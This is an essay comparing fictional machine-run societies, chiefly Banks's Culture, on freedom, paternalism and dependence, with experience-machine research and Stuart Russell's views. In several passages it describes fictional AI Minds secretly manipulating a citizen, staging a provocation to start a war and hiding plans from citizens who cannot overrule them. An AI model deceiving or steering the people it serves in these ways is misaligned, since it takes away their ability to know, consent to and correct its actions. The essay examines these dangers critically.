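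This answer is a good one for climbers, and probably for composers. One of Yudkowsky's commenters observed that people still hold chess tournaments although computers play better. In "With Folded Hands", Gay Underhill gave up the violin because she could never be as good as the humanoids, but a society that wanted to hear a human violinist might have encouraged her to continue.

The Mind's answer works less well for someone who wants a result more than a struggle. A medical researcher who has spent ten years looking for a cure won't feel much better if a Mind finds it in a second and then admires her effort. She should be glad for the patients, but she has lost her reason for doing the work. She could carry on for the intellectual pleasure, as Suits's scientist does, but that would be a different activity.

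### Being needed

Yudkowsky writes that the Minds "don't need the humans, and yet the humans need to be needed". Most people already aren't needed very much. If an accountant resigns, her firm will usually replace her within a few months. One of Yudkowsky's commenters said that he wouldn't be the main character in the story of intelligent life anyway, so he didn't see why he should care who was.

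That deals with the wish to be individually important, but people can also take satisfaction in a small share of something necessary. No single farmer is indispensable, yet everyone would go hungry if all farmers stopped working. In the Culture, machines would still feed everyone without any human work. A few exceptional people do help the Minds. Gualeni mentions Fal 'Ngeestra, a character in *Consider Phlebas* who finds surprising approaches to complex problems. Her gift is too rare to make much difference to the other thirty trillion people.

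Heath's argument about hobbies overlooks that people need one another for more than food. An activity can be optional at the start and still matter once other people depend on it. Nobody has to join a choir, but a soloist who walks out on the day of the concert lets everybody down. A mother in the Culture didn't have to have a child, and a Mind could keep the child fed, but the child would miss her if she left. Many retired people fill their lives mainly with family, friends and things they enjoy. Some feel lost without their jobs, while others are happier than they were at work. It is harder to say whether this would be enough for four hundred years.

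Citizens who want more can apply to join Contact, though it turns most people away. They can also have their personalities copied into machines, which goes some way towards what Yudkowsky wants, although a copied person isn't yet a Mind. Or they can move to a poorer society that still needs people to dig wells. A well-digger there would be useful to her neighbours every day, but the work might feel less worthwhile if she thought about how quickly Contact could have done it.

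## The Culture: whether its citizens are free or well managed

Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, goes to the Empire of Azad because a drone that helped him cheat is threatening to expose him. The drone, Mawhrin-Skel, says that Special Circumstances rejected it for its bad character, and demands that Gurgeh get its job back. At the end of the novel Banks reveals to the reader, but not to Gurgeh, that the drone was working for Special Circumstances all along and went with him to Azad under another name.

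Banks wrote that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, and most of its people do live as they please. Gurgeh, in *The Player of Games*, thinks he does too, but the Minds need a game player and secretly arrange his life to get one. They could do the same to anybody, so a citizen's feeling of being free is weak evidence that he is free.

### How Special Circumstances used Gurgeh

Gurgeh could have confessed to cheating and stayed at home, though he would have lost his good name. An old friend who used to work for Special Circumstances had warned him that its Minds were "gamblers, too, and used to winning".

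*The State at Play* (Horová, 2022) describes how the steering continued on Azad. In one match the loser faced castration. To keep Gurgeh playing, his drone showed him the secret television channels on which Azad's rulers watched torture and murder, and he then beat his opponent without further qualms. The cruelty was real, but the drone chose when to reveal it. The night before the final, the drone told the Emperor that the Culture would take over his empire if he lost. Facing defeat, the Emperor set fire to the board and ordered his guards to kill everyone in the room. His empire then fell apart without an invasion.

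Horová points out that the plan could only work if Gurgeh didn't know about it. That explains the secrecy but does little to excuse it, because Gurgeh had agreed to play in a tournament, not to bring down a government. Azad's victims may be better off, though the Culture apparently didn't stay to help them. Gurgeh came home less bored, but any good the plan did him was incidental to what the Minds wanted.

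The drone may be unreliable, because it also narrates the novel and admits to making up whatever it didn't witness. Norman, in *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, suggests that the final revelation could be a bluff, and that the drone really was an outcast scheming to return. In that case Special Circumstances planned less of the plot than it appears, though Gurgeh was no better informed.

The rest of the Culture knew even less than he did. Norman notes that Special Circumstances hid the existence of Azad from most citizens. Citizens may call a vote on anything they like, but most couldn't call one on Azad because they didn't know it existed.

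### A language that encourages clear thinking

Everyone in the Culture speaks Marain, an artificial language. The critic Alan Jacobs wrote in The New Atlantis in 2009 that the Minds invented it to shape the consciousness of its speakers. On Azad, Gurgeh switches to the local language, and his drone notices that his play has become callous. After speaking Marain again for some time, he starts to arrange his pieces like the Culture itself, with no hierarchy and with authority spread across the board.

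This is weak evidence for the power of language, since a man who spends months among torturers, playing a game about conquest, might grow callous in any language. But the drone believes Marain matters, and so did Banks. He told Roberts that the Culture had wanted a universal language free of cultural bias, with built-in "encouragements to think clearly and rationally". He added that it was also meant to encourage humane thinking and so wasn't really neutral.

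Marain, the Culture's language, resembles the sleep-teaching in *Brave New World* because both shape people before they can judge what is happening to them. Sleep-teaching makes Huxley's Betas glad to be Betas and worse at questioning their lives. By contrast, if Marain really does help people think more clearly, it would make them better at noticing when the Minds are wrong or deceiving them. But the Minds decided what counts as clear thinking, and someone who has spoken only Marain would find it hard to tell whether the Minds had left something out.

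### Minds that start a war

Banks looks most closely at how Minds deal with one another in *Excession* (1996). A black sphere, apparently made by a far superior civilisation, appears in space, and a group of Minds takes charge of the Culture's response. Some of them also secretly want to stop the Affront, a species that is systematically cruel to its subjects and its own females. They trick the Affront into stealing a fleet of stored Culture warships so that the Culture will have an excuse to fight it.

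The Culture's citizens voted on the Idiran War, but in *Excession* a few Minds fake the provocation for a war with the Affront and so decide the question for everyone else. The Affront are as nasty as the plotters think, and there may be a good case for war, but Banks himself compared the behaviour of some of these Minds to that of barbarian kings promised gold in the hills.

People have little influence on the Culture's important affairs. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska (2018) quotes a passage that contrasts human scheming, which amounts to practical jokes and petty jealousies, with that of Minds, which may change the course of another civilisation. She adds that the machines in the novel deal with important matters while the human population remains blissfully ignorant of them.

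The Minds meddle in private life too. The ship *Sleeper Service* feels guilty about encouraging a love affair that ended badly. The woman, Dajeil, has lived alone on board for forty years, and the ship will help with the crisis only if somebody brings her former lover to it. When Dajeil says she doesn't want to see him, the ship's avatar, a body it uses for talking to people, protests, "But I brought him all this way!" The scene is touching and the ship means well, but it has used an emergency to get one citizen brought to it so that it can ease its guilt about another.

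### The war on Chel

The Minds' worst accident is the Chelgrian civil war in the backstory of *Look to Windward*. The Chelgrians lived under a strict caste system. Contact decided that the castes were holding them back and secretly fostered a movement for equality. The war that followed killed billions of Chelgrians, and the Culture then admitted what it had done.

Jacobs asks why such clever Minds didn't foresee this. Unless Banks was careless, Jacobs thinks, the Minds are good at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs, and much worse at managing anyone else. This would make peace within the Culture look like a result of control. But an Orbital where everyone has enough is also easier to predict than a planet in revolt, whatever language people speak. The Minds also rely on statistics, so even a method that works ninety-nine times in a hundred will sometimes fail.

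Banks gave roughly the same answer when Roberts suggested that Chel showed the statistical approach to be flawed. He replied that nobody gets it right every time. He said the war was the Culture's mistake, "but at least they admit it", and that the failure would make later interventions more cautious. He hoped readers could see how horrified and guilty the Culture felt.

The admission matters a good deal, because the Culture took responsibility for billions of deaths when it could have kept quiet, whereas Asimov's Machines hid their part in even a canal's delay. But neither the Chelgrians nor the Culture's own citizens had any say beforehand, and the secrecy continued afterward. At the end of the novel, the Culture sends an assassin to kill one of the Chelgrians who plotted against it, and the killing is extremely gruesome. Jacobs finds this more disturbing than the war, because nobody else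 is there to be frightened by it and he can see no purpose in the cruelty.

### What the Minds leave alone

The Minds could manage people far more closely than they do. According to Norman, they can watch every part of the Culture's habitats at all times. They use this ability mostly to rescue people from accidents, but he points out that a worse regime could use the same system for repression. Citizens can tell the Minds to stop listening to their conversations, and the Minds seem to comply. The Minds also leave people's thoughts alone. In *Excession*, Banks writes that thought and memory are almost the only private property the Culture recognises, and that even considering reading someone's mind is the height of bad manners.

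One ship, the *Grey Area*, breaks the rule against reading people's minds. The other ships despise it, shun it and call it by an obscene nickname, but they don't stop it, which makes the rule look weaker than a law. But a single offender among so many Minds suggests that nearly all of them keep the rule without anyone forcing them to. A Mind that wanted complete control over people would start by reading their thoughts, so this restraint is the best evidence in the novels that the Minds aren't simply controlling everyone.

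But privacy protects the Minds as well. In *The Player of Games*, as Norman quotes it, a citizen can look up nearly anything in the Culture's public records, but a Mind's own memory is as sacrosanct as the contents of a human brain. The same privacy that protects people from the powerful also means that no citizen has a right to see a Mind's plans for a war.

The Culture's open votes and the real chance to leave still count in its favour. The Peace faction, which rejected the Idiran War, left unharmed, whereas Huxley's Controllers would never have let so large a group go. Citizens can therefore reject what the Minds do openly, but they have almost no defence against what the Minds do in secret.

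### Jacobs's liberal utopia

Jacobs calls the Culture a liberal utopia because it lets individuals choose almost everything about their own lives, but he also thinks it rests on paternalism. The Minds hold all the power, and they judge other societies mainly by how closely they resemble the Culture. They guide the promising ones whether or not those societies want it. In *Matter* (2008), the Culture installs Holse, a sardonic servant, as a political leader in his own country. He has no special talent or public spirit, but the Culture considers him adequate. Jacobs compares this policy with George W. Bush's wish to spread American democracy by force, a comparison that Banks, who despised Bush, would have hated.

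He also compares Special Circumstances to the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child locked up in misery. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the Culture would be just as rich if Contact had never heard of Chel. Banks told Roberts that no downtrodden masses support the Culture. At its worst, he said, the Culture was like the lady of the manor taking food to the villagers, except that it hadn't made them poor. That is true of most places the Culture visits, but the Culture itself caused the disaster on Chel.

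The Minds treat citizens at home with a gentler paternalism. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, they don't take people's knives away, and they let a man climb a cliff without a safety device if he wants to. They influence how people think and what they know, which is easy to overlook because it seldom stops anyone from doing anything. Norman similarly thinks the Minds perform many of the functions of a state, including education, health care and defence, but that people hardly notice a state is there because the Minds' technology is so much a part of everyday life.

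In November 2026 the critic Paul Graham Raven announced in *cultural critique commencing* that he would reread all of Banks's science fiction in the light of Jacobs's essay. He had wondered for years how left-wing fans and the free-market titans of the technology industry, most famously Elon Musk, could both hold up the Culture as an example. He argues that the Culture is liberalism on a vast scale, and that both groups are closer to the liberal centre, and to each other, than they like to think.

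Banks would have objected, since he told Roberts that the Culture was "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and that he pretty much despised American libertarianism. Raven can answer that he is interpreting the text, not Banks's politics. Norman objects more persuasively that liberalism grew up with markets and property, so a society that has abolished both is an odd example of it.

A simpler explanation may be that each group admires a different half of the Culture and can treat the rest as unimportant. Socialists like that it has no money and no bosses. People who build rockets and dislike regulators like its enormous spaceships, brilliant machines and nearly invisible government. This also explains why neither group worries much about Gurgeh. A socialist may think the fall of Azad justified lying to him, and a billionaire may imagine himself as one of the planners.

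### The case for calling it a dystopia

Some readers go further than Jacobs and argue that the Culture is a dystopia whose citizens don't know that anyone controls them. They point to how similar the citizens are, despite coming from several species. Even Gurgeh, whose friends find him odd and rather primitive, would pass unnoticed on Earth. When Special Circumstances needs somebody really ruthless, it hires an outsider. Nobody fills a continent with copies of himself and raises them as followers, although the technology would allow it. These readers conclude that the Minds must be limiting how much citizens differ, through genes, propaganda or both.

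Other readers have replied that poverty and fear produce much of the world's bad behaviour, so people who have never known either might well be content with parties and gossip. They also argue that if the Culture did breed out the lack of conscience that makes some people dangerous, everyone benefited.

The evidence that Culture citizens are uniform is thin, because Banks describes a few dozen out of trillions and chose them to suit his plots. Their genetic alteration isn't much of a secret either, since Norman says that citizens carry changes meant to remove antisocial and prejudiced tendencies. The founders of Diaspar also changed their descendants' characters, but they removed the curiosity that might have led people to question the city. The Culture seems to have removed some cruelty and left people able to argue, refuse and secede.

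The second part of the dystopian argument is about Minds that go wrong. Occasionally one drifts so far from the others that they destroy it. On this view, they wouldn't need to do so if they could reliably detect bad intentions in advance. The established Minds must therefore keep order by being stronger than any newcomer, and the founders' values have lasted because force protects them.

The usual reply is that any lasting society has to protect some of its values, including tolerance. If the Culture allowed anyone to raise an army of fanatics, it wouldn't stay tolerant for long. The Eccentric ships and the Peace faction also suggest that the Minds use force to protect only a few values. A ship can reject the Culture's whole way of life and leave, as long as it doesn't kill people.

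One reply is a larger concession than the others. On this view, people are the Minds' pets, with excellent food and medical care and no control over anything important, but this may be about the best they could expect from machines so much cleverer than they are. If that is right, the Culture could still be a good place to live, but it would be strange to call its people free.

### A kind master

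The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the word *domination* for being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may spend every day as he likes, but only with the master's permission, which the master can withdraw at any time. Another of Pettit's examples is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband dotes on her and lets her do almost anything. The law and custom of the time would back him if he stopped allowing it, so for Pettit she isn't free. She would need rights she could use against him, because even a gentler husband would still have that power over her.

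This objection differs from the complaint about paternalism, which is about what the Minds actually do. Even if they had never deceived Gurgeh or interfered on Chel, Pettit would still ask what could stop them from doing so.

If the Mind that runs an Orbital were determined to keep its inhabitants there for their own safety, they couldn't stop it by themselves. Votes wouldn't stop it, because the Mind carries them out itself, and neither would snubs, since the *Grey Area* has carried on despite being shunned. To escape, people would need a ship, and a ship of any size has a Mind of its own. In *Excession*, Banks writes that a Mind, like an old electric computer, becomes a lump of matter if somebody pulls out its plug, but he never shows ordinary citizens in a position to do this.

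Other Minds could probably stop a Mind that abused its power, since they are as clever as it is and have warships. But they are less likely to stop Minds they trust to handle emergencies. In *Excession*, some Minds become suspicious of a plot by such Minds, but too late to prevent the war.

Minds checking one another doesn't satisfy Pettit either. Slave-owners sometimes restrained a cruel neighbour, which made his slaves safer, but the slaves still depended on what slave-owners thought acceptable. Similarly, the other Minds limit any one Mind's power over people, but together the Minds have as much power as they choose to use.

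When Roberts asked about control, Banks said that the Culture's unthinking machinery, which he kept separate from the Minds, is absolutely at people's command, and that they never feel it is controlling them. A citizen commands her house and her drug glands, but not the Hub Mind.

Gurgeh puts the position more bluntly before he leaves for Azad, telling a friend that "the individual is obsolete" and that people are safe because they don't matter. Norman disagrees, and quotes Banks's line that the Culture *was* every single human and machine in it. That may be a fair description of who belongs, but people can belong to a society without being able to overrule its strongest members.

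This may matter less if the Minds stay kind. Part of what makes domination bad is that it makes people flatter their master, watch his moods and keep their opinions to themselves. Culture citizens do none of this. They are cheerfully rude to drones, and Ziller can grumble at his Hub without worry. Pettit's test may also be too strict here, because it is hard to see how people could hold final power over beings that think millions of times faster than they do.

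The Culture's citizens could have more power than Banks gives them. A panel of citizens could be allowed to read the plans of Minds that act in secret on the Culture's behalf, as an exception to the privacy of thought. The panel would need another Mind to explain much of what it read, and in an emergency there might be no time to consult it. But Contact had been watching Chel in secret before it interfered, so there may have been time for a panel to review the plan, and a member might have asked what would happen if the castes fought back.

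## Which features make dependence look degrading or benign

Citizens of the Culture can't overrule the Minds, and passengers on the *Axiom* can't overrule their autopilot, but only the Culture makes many readers want to live there. The table compares the seven societies feature by feature, as they are during the main part of each story, before anyone escapes or anything collapses.

| | Forster's Machine | World State | Williamson's robots | Asimov's Machines | Diaspar | *Axiom* | Culture |
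|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can it be repaired?** | No | Yes, by the Controllers | No, the robots prevent it | Not by people alone | It repairs itself | Yes, if someone reaches the switch | Yes, by the Minds |
| **Who forms people's wants?** | Custom and the Book | The Controllers | People, until surgery | People, as far as anyone knows | The founders, long ago | Buy n Large | Upbringing, altered genes and a designed language |
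| **Refusal** | Small things only | Some, for Alphas, at a price | None | Yes, but the Machines plan around it | Most things | Small things only | Nearly everything |
| **Exit** | Expulsion, which most think fatal | Islands, if a Controller agrees | None | None | Possible, but fear prevents it | None | Yes, without the technology |
| **A say in common decisions** | None | None | None | In name only | None over the city's design | None | Votes, but not on secret plans |
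| **Knowledge of the truth** | False beliefs about the surface | Controllers only | Yes, until surgery | The Machines hide their aims | A false history | A secret order | Good, apart from secret operations |
| **Room for novelty** | Almost none | Officials suppress it | Only if harmless | As the Machines see fit | One Unique in 67 million years | Almost none | Children, travel, other societies |
| **Is the machine a person with values?** | No | Human rulers instead | A mind with one rule | A mind serving the First Law | Conscious, but bound by old instructions | A character with one order | Yes |

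Some of these entries are debatable. Diaspar's railway still runs, for example, so anyone who could bear the terror would be free to go.

Forster's Machine and the Culture differ on every feature in the table, so comparing them can't show which features make dependence look degrading or benign. Comparing societies that have a lot in common is more useful.

### Pairs with a lot in common

Diaspar and the Culture have both lasted for thousands of years or more. Conscious machines run them, and their people have very long lives and can play in simulations that seem real. Daily life in the Culture also changes little. Banks writes that several generations may use the same aircraft, and that people accustomed to constant change might find such a life either very peaceful or rather disappointing. Durability and a quiet life therefore can't explain why Diaspar seems sadder. Unlike Diaspar, the Culture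 has children, knows what is outside and lets people go and look. Diaspar could have much the same without changing the machines that feed its people.

The World State and the Culture both provide safe drugs and plenty of sex, but only Culture citizens set their own dose. If Mustapha Mond replaced Lenina's *soma* ration with a drug gland, she would probably take as much as before, because the state has taught her since childhood to treat every sad mood with *soma*. Control over the dose matters more to someone whose upbringing has left her able to want something else. The same is true of sex. Lenina's friend scolds her for staying with one man, but in the Culture, Banks says, families come in every possible combination, and the most common household is a loosely related group of several generations.

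Control over the dose also matters because whoever has it can misuse it. A Hub that ran everyone's glands might for years give people the doses they would have chosen, and then calm an Orbital's angry residents the night before a vote.

A guardian's restraint seems to affect readers much more than its strength does. Williamson's humanoids and the Minds are both strong enough to stop people from hurting themselves, but the humanoids forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", in the words of Kirkus Reviews, while a Mind will let a man climb a cliff without a safety device. If Sledge had added a clause to the Prime Directive allowing adults to take risks they understood, Aurora Underhill would have her knives and novels back, and nobody would need brain surgery to stop missing them. The humanoids would be as powerful as ever, and Sledge still couldn't correct any other mistake in the Directive,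 but most of the horror would be gone.

Asimov's Machines already have this restraint. They leave people their hobbies and risks, and steer history in secret, as the Minds sometimes do. Yet it is hard to imagine anyone longing to live under them as people long to live in the Culture. The Culture is richer and its citizens can leave, but its Minds are also people. They tease, quarrel and feel guilty, whereas the Machines decline to explain themselves. A Mind that can feel ashamed has a reason to behave well, and other Minds can shun it if it doesn't, so personality gives people some protection. It also makes the Minds good company, but an untrustworthy guardian could be good company too.

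### Taking features away from the Culture

A hypothetical example can show what individual features contribute. A woman on one of the Culture's Orbitals makes pots, goes climbing on her days off and votes when she remembers to. She has never wanted to live anywhere else.

If the Minds stopped letting anyone leave, a citizen would still make pots, climb and vote as before, and might not notice the change for years. The loss would become obvious when people disagreed about something serious. The Peace faction, for example, would have had to remain part of a society fighting a war the faction thought wrong. A Hub that treated people badly would no longer risk losing them. The Culture would still be pleasant, but its people would have to hope that it stayed well governed.

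If the borders were open again but the potter could not refuse help, the Hub would catch her whenever she slipped, treat any illness it found and adjust her glands when she was gloomy. She could still leave, but only by giving up its medical care along with its interference. Sledge's exemption gave him almost the same choice under the humanoids. The potter's life would get worse within a day, unless the Hub adjusted her glands so well that she stopped minding.

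In the last case, she can refuse again, but the Hub lies to her. It tells her that a war has destroyed every other civilisation and that everyone who left the Culture is dead. She may still decline any service and board any ship, but she never wants to go. Her days feel the same as before, and if anyone asks, she says sincerely that she has chosen to stay. The Culture has become something like Diaspar without the fear. Her right to leave is now useless to her, and although she can still refuse pain relief, she can't object to plans she has never heard of.

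The potter would probably feel the loss of her ability to refuse most, but losing access to the truth does more damage, because it makes her other protections useless without her noticing. The Culture in the novels already withholds the truth to a small extent, since Special Circumstances hid the Empire of Azad from most citizens. If the Minds also stopped people from leaving or refusing, and hid the truth from them completely, the Culture would become Brave New World's World State without the castes, and its people might still say they were happy.

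### Neither control nor usefulness

Even with all the Culture's protections, its people don't control the Minds, and the Minds could manage without them. The Culture's appeal to its admirers therefore can't depend on humans being in control or being needed. This is a problem for anyone who says the other societies are horrifying because their people have lost control or become useless.

The World State in *Brave New World* is also a difficult case, because human beings govern it and its workers tend the machines, yet it still repels most readers. An Epsilon gains nothing from having human rulers if he isn't one of them, and his job doesn't make up for the damage the hatchery did to his brain.

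None of this proves that control and usefulness are worthless, because readers can love the Culture and still wish its people had more of both. Yudkowsky would like the Culture's health and freedom without the Minds. Some admirers may also imagine a more important role for themselves than they would get. Gurgeh brings down an empire, and most of the other Culture people readers get to know are agents or rare talents. A reader who dreams of moving there probably imagines joining Contact, which turns most applicants away.

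Critics of the Culture can answer that readers who want to live there notice the rewards but overlook the loss of autonomy. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI, defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, from one's own motives and without external control. It argues that no reward can adequately compensate for losing it, and recalls the old claim that a happy slave did not need to be freed. Admirers also tend to start with the parties and the spaceships, while Alan Jacobs says in The New Atlantis that nobody can understand the Culture's philosophy or its limitations without first understanding the Minds.

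The critics are right that wanting a life doesn't make it good, since Lenina wants hers. But "no reward" is too strong. People give up some autonomy when they join an army or take a demanding job, and a man in constant agony might reasonably give up much more to end it. The potter also has plenty of autonomy by the paper's definition, at least while the Minds leave her alone. She arranges her own days and chooses her own friends. She has no way to stop the Minds from interfering, but she may never feel that lack. The disagreement between admirers and critics is therefore partly about whether something can be bad for a person if it never affects how her life feels.

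### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick invented a test for this by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In a 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, they enter for life and forget that they entered. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else may use one too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

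If pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well, as hedonists believe, people who care only about their own good should enter Nozick's experience machine. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and many philosophers have treated their refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 13 percent of 1,642 philosophers said they would enter or leaned that way, and 77 percent said they wouldn't.

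In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked whether people would leave an experience machine, rather than whether they would enter one. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine learning that, because of a mistake, their whole lives so far had been a program in such a machine. He then asked if they wanted to unplug. He told some of them nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Even in the Monaco group, only about half were willing to leave. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real, a tendency that psychologists call status quo bias.

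His evidence was thin, because each version went to only 24 students. Between the unknown life and the one in Monaco, the difference was a single student. Later researchers changed other parts of the story:

- Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students what would be best for a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there.
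- Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the machine no more enjoyable than reality.
- Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world.
- Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, told some people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

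| Researchers | The alternative to reality | Who answered | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's machine | 79 students | 84% |
| De Brigard | Staying in the machine; real life unknown | 24 students | 54% |
| De Brigard | Staying in the machine; real life in prison | 24 students | 13% |
| De Brigard | Staying in the machine; real life in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers | A much happier machine life for Boris | About 80 students | About 45% |
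| Rowland | An equally happy machine life for Boris | 81 people online | 90% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | Not given here | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | Not given here | 47% |
| Weijers | A happier machine life for oneself | 140 people online | 58% |
| Weijers | The same, after family and friends have gone in | 101 people online | 32% |

Weijers found a gap of about 40 percentage points between responses to Nozick's machine and to the version with Boris. His 2018 slides attribute about 16 points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to giving the stranger a past split equally between the machine and reality. These changes have a large effect even though they have little to do with the value of reality.

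Rowland objects that De Brigard only reversed the status quo bias rather than removing it, since his students had to imagine that the machine was already their home. Far more of them stayed when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, so they weren't choosing only what was familiar. Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality for enough pleasure. His own result fits this well, because nearly everyone chose reality when Boris gave up nothing for it.

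The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rowland's study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. The flaw is real but probably didn't change the outcome much. Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

Some people may also have been protecting their relationships, since unplugging in De Brigard's story could mean losing everyone they had ever known, as Basil Smith pointed out in 2011. Weijers's findings support him. About two-thirds of people thought they should go into a machine if their family and friends had already done so, even though they would meet only imitations of them. People evidently value contact with reality partly because their friends are there.

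De Brigard maintains his view in a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, where he also blames aversion to risk and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life users meet other real people there, so they may be enjoying the company that Nozick's machine only imitates.

These results affect how much weight to give anyone's first reaction to the seven societies. Readers would have to give up their own lives to enter Diaspar, while its citizens would have to give up the city to leave. If people favour whatever they already have, readers will judge Diaspar too harshly and its citizens too kindly. It would be fairer to ask about someone like Boris, who had spent half his life in Diaspar and half in Lys. Alvin comes closest to this in the novel, though he was born without the fear most citizens have.

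The experiments also help to separate the Culture from the societies that deceive their people. Rowland's result suggests that most people would think worse of Diaspar for its false history, even if the truth made nobody happier. Weijers's suggests that many would accept a lie in return for a much happier life. The Culture's citizens rarely face that choice, because they can be happy without being deceived. Its drug glands resemble the pill more than the machine, and more people accepted the pill, perhaps because it left them in touch with the world or just because pills are familiar.

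The Culture also has something close to experience machines. Banks describes virtual games so absorbing that players can forget the real world exists and need a sustained effort to return to it. At times, people in the Culture spent much of their lives in virtual worlds, but the fashion passed. This history shows that a society can include experience machines without becoming one, provided that people know what they are entering and can come out. Because Banks made it up, it isn't evidence of what real people would do.

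People don't always answer the question researchers ask. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's study ignored some part of the story. Some worried that the machine would break down, and others thought of their duties to relatives, though the researchers had told them not to. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found philosophers only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, about 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of others had added something to the story or ignored part of it. Clarke's readers may do the same. He says that Diaspar will never fail, but a reader who has just finished "The Machine Stops" may doubt it.

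The researchers varied pleasure, company, the starting point and contact with reality, but not whether people could refuse, vote, or come and go. Their results therefore support the importance of truth more directly than that of any other feature in the comparison.

### Tone, viewpoint and beautiful bodies

Seven stories are too few to separate eight features. Even if each feature could only be present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations. Authors also change several features at once, and an author who wants to condemn a society usually gives it several faults. Vashti, for example, has no say, believes false things about the surface and is toothless.

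Some authors make their judgment clear before the story starts. The magazine's tagline for "With Folded Hands" contained a warning to its first readers, and Huxley opened *Brave New World* with a passage from the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who hoped that educated people would look for ways to avoid utopia and return to a less perfect, freer society. That passage probably turned most readers against the hatchery before they read about it.

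The choice of viewpoint character also affects how dependence looks. Kuno, John and Alvin don't fit in where they are, and WALL-E comes to the *Axiom* as an outsider, so the reader shares their discomfort. Banks often sends his characters to places as cruel as Azad, and almost any home would look good by comparison. Vashti's room might likewise have seemed rather cosy if Forster had shown it through the eyes of a starving miner.

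Characters' bodies have a similar effect. Culture citizens look young for most of their lives, and Banks gave most of them improved sexual organs. If they instead looked as bald and pale as Vashti, but were healthy, admired one another's looks and kept every freedom they have in the novels, every entry in the table would stay the same. Yet some readers who would like to live in the Culture would probably no longer want to.

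Evidence on how much these features sway readers is harder to find. ISPR's *Study* (2025) describes an experiment from a neighbouring field, in which people took a virtual ride on a Hyperloop, a proposed high-speed transport system that runs through tubes. The version meant to put them off relied on details such as a broken ticket machine and a sick bag in the seatback, without narration or open argument. Participants often missed these clues, and most enjoyed the ride. One said that in virtual reality "it just felt like I was on a fast train".

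Readers of a novel have more time to think than people on a virtual ride, but a reader enjoying a trip on a General Systems Vehicle may pay just as little attention to the secret operations and the slap-drones. Researchers could test this by giving groups of readers a chapter about life on an Orbital, changing only the citizens' looks for one group and only their right to leave for another. If the looks affected readers' opinions of the society more than the right to leave did, the Culture's popularity would be poor evidence that its people live well.

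## How AI researchers and technology leaders use the stories

Writers who warn that AI could leave people idle and helpless usually cite "The Machine Stops" or *WALL-E*, and executives who expect AI to make everyone rich usually cite the Culture novels. Both groups borrow only part of a story, and the part they leave out is sometimes what made the fictional society bad or good.

### Russell on losing purpose

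Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned for years that powerful machines might pursue the wrong goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he also asked what could go wrong if they did what people wanted. He discussed this worry in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, and called "The Machine Stops" "a pretty good exploration" of it. In the story, the Machine looks after everyone, and hardly anyone has anything useful to do. Russell joked that Forster had invented the online course in 1909, since his characters spend their days giving and hearing lectures. A nuclear war or a ruined climate would be a disaster, he said, but so would a future in which people had lost their purpose and most had little autonomy, knowledge or awareness.

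Russell thinks this could happen because curiosity and skill don't come naturally. Children who grow up alone in the wild don't write poetry or wonder about physics. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because society would have collapsed if they hadn't. People reward learning with grades and Nobel prizes, but he argues that these customs exist because the learning was useful. Once machines make it unnecessary, he thinks learning might decline very rapidly unless people act to prevent this.

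Forster's story shows where the decay might end. Russell's argument doesn't depend on the Machine breaking down, because he thinks Vashti's life is a disaster even while everything works. But he leaves out that Forster's society kills strong infants and threatens Kuno, who got fit once he had a reason to. A society that handed its work to machines but otherwise left people alone might have many more people like him. The story therefore supports Russell's fear of rapid decay less than it seems to.

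Russell has long argued that a fairly simple change in how people build AI would remove much of the danger. Air Mail, introducing him in August 2026, asked whether Hollywood had lulled people into dismissing runaway machines as science fiction, which would mean that stories have hindered his warnings as well as helped them.

### Machines that sometimes say no

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes changing the objectives engineers give machines. They normally give a machine a fixed one, and a capable machine will pursue it even if people object, as Williamson's humanoids did. Under Russell's three principles, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those are, and it learns about them from what people do. Because such a machine might be wrong about what people want, it has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off.

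Russell says the first principle also deals with enfeeblement. He assumes that people "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled", so a machine that understood their preferences would sometimes decline to help. It might refuse to tie someone's shoelaces and tell him to do it himself, as parents eventually do with a child.

A machine would have to start declining tasks while people could still do them. On Forster's air-ship, a passenger is left to pick up his own book, but by then he is no longer able to.

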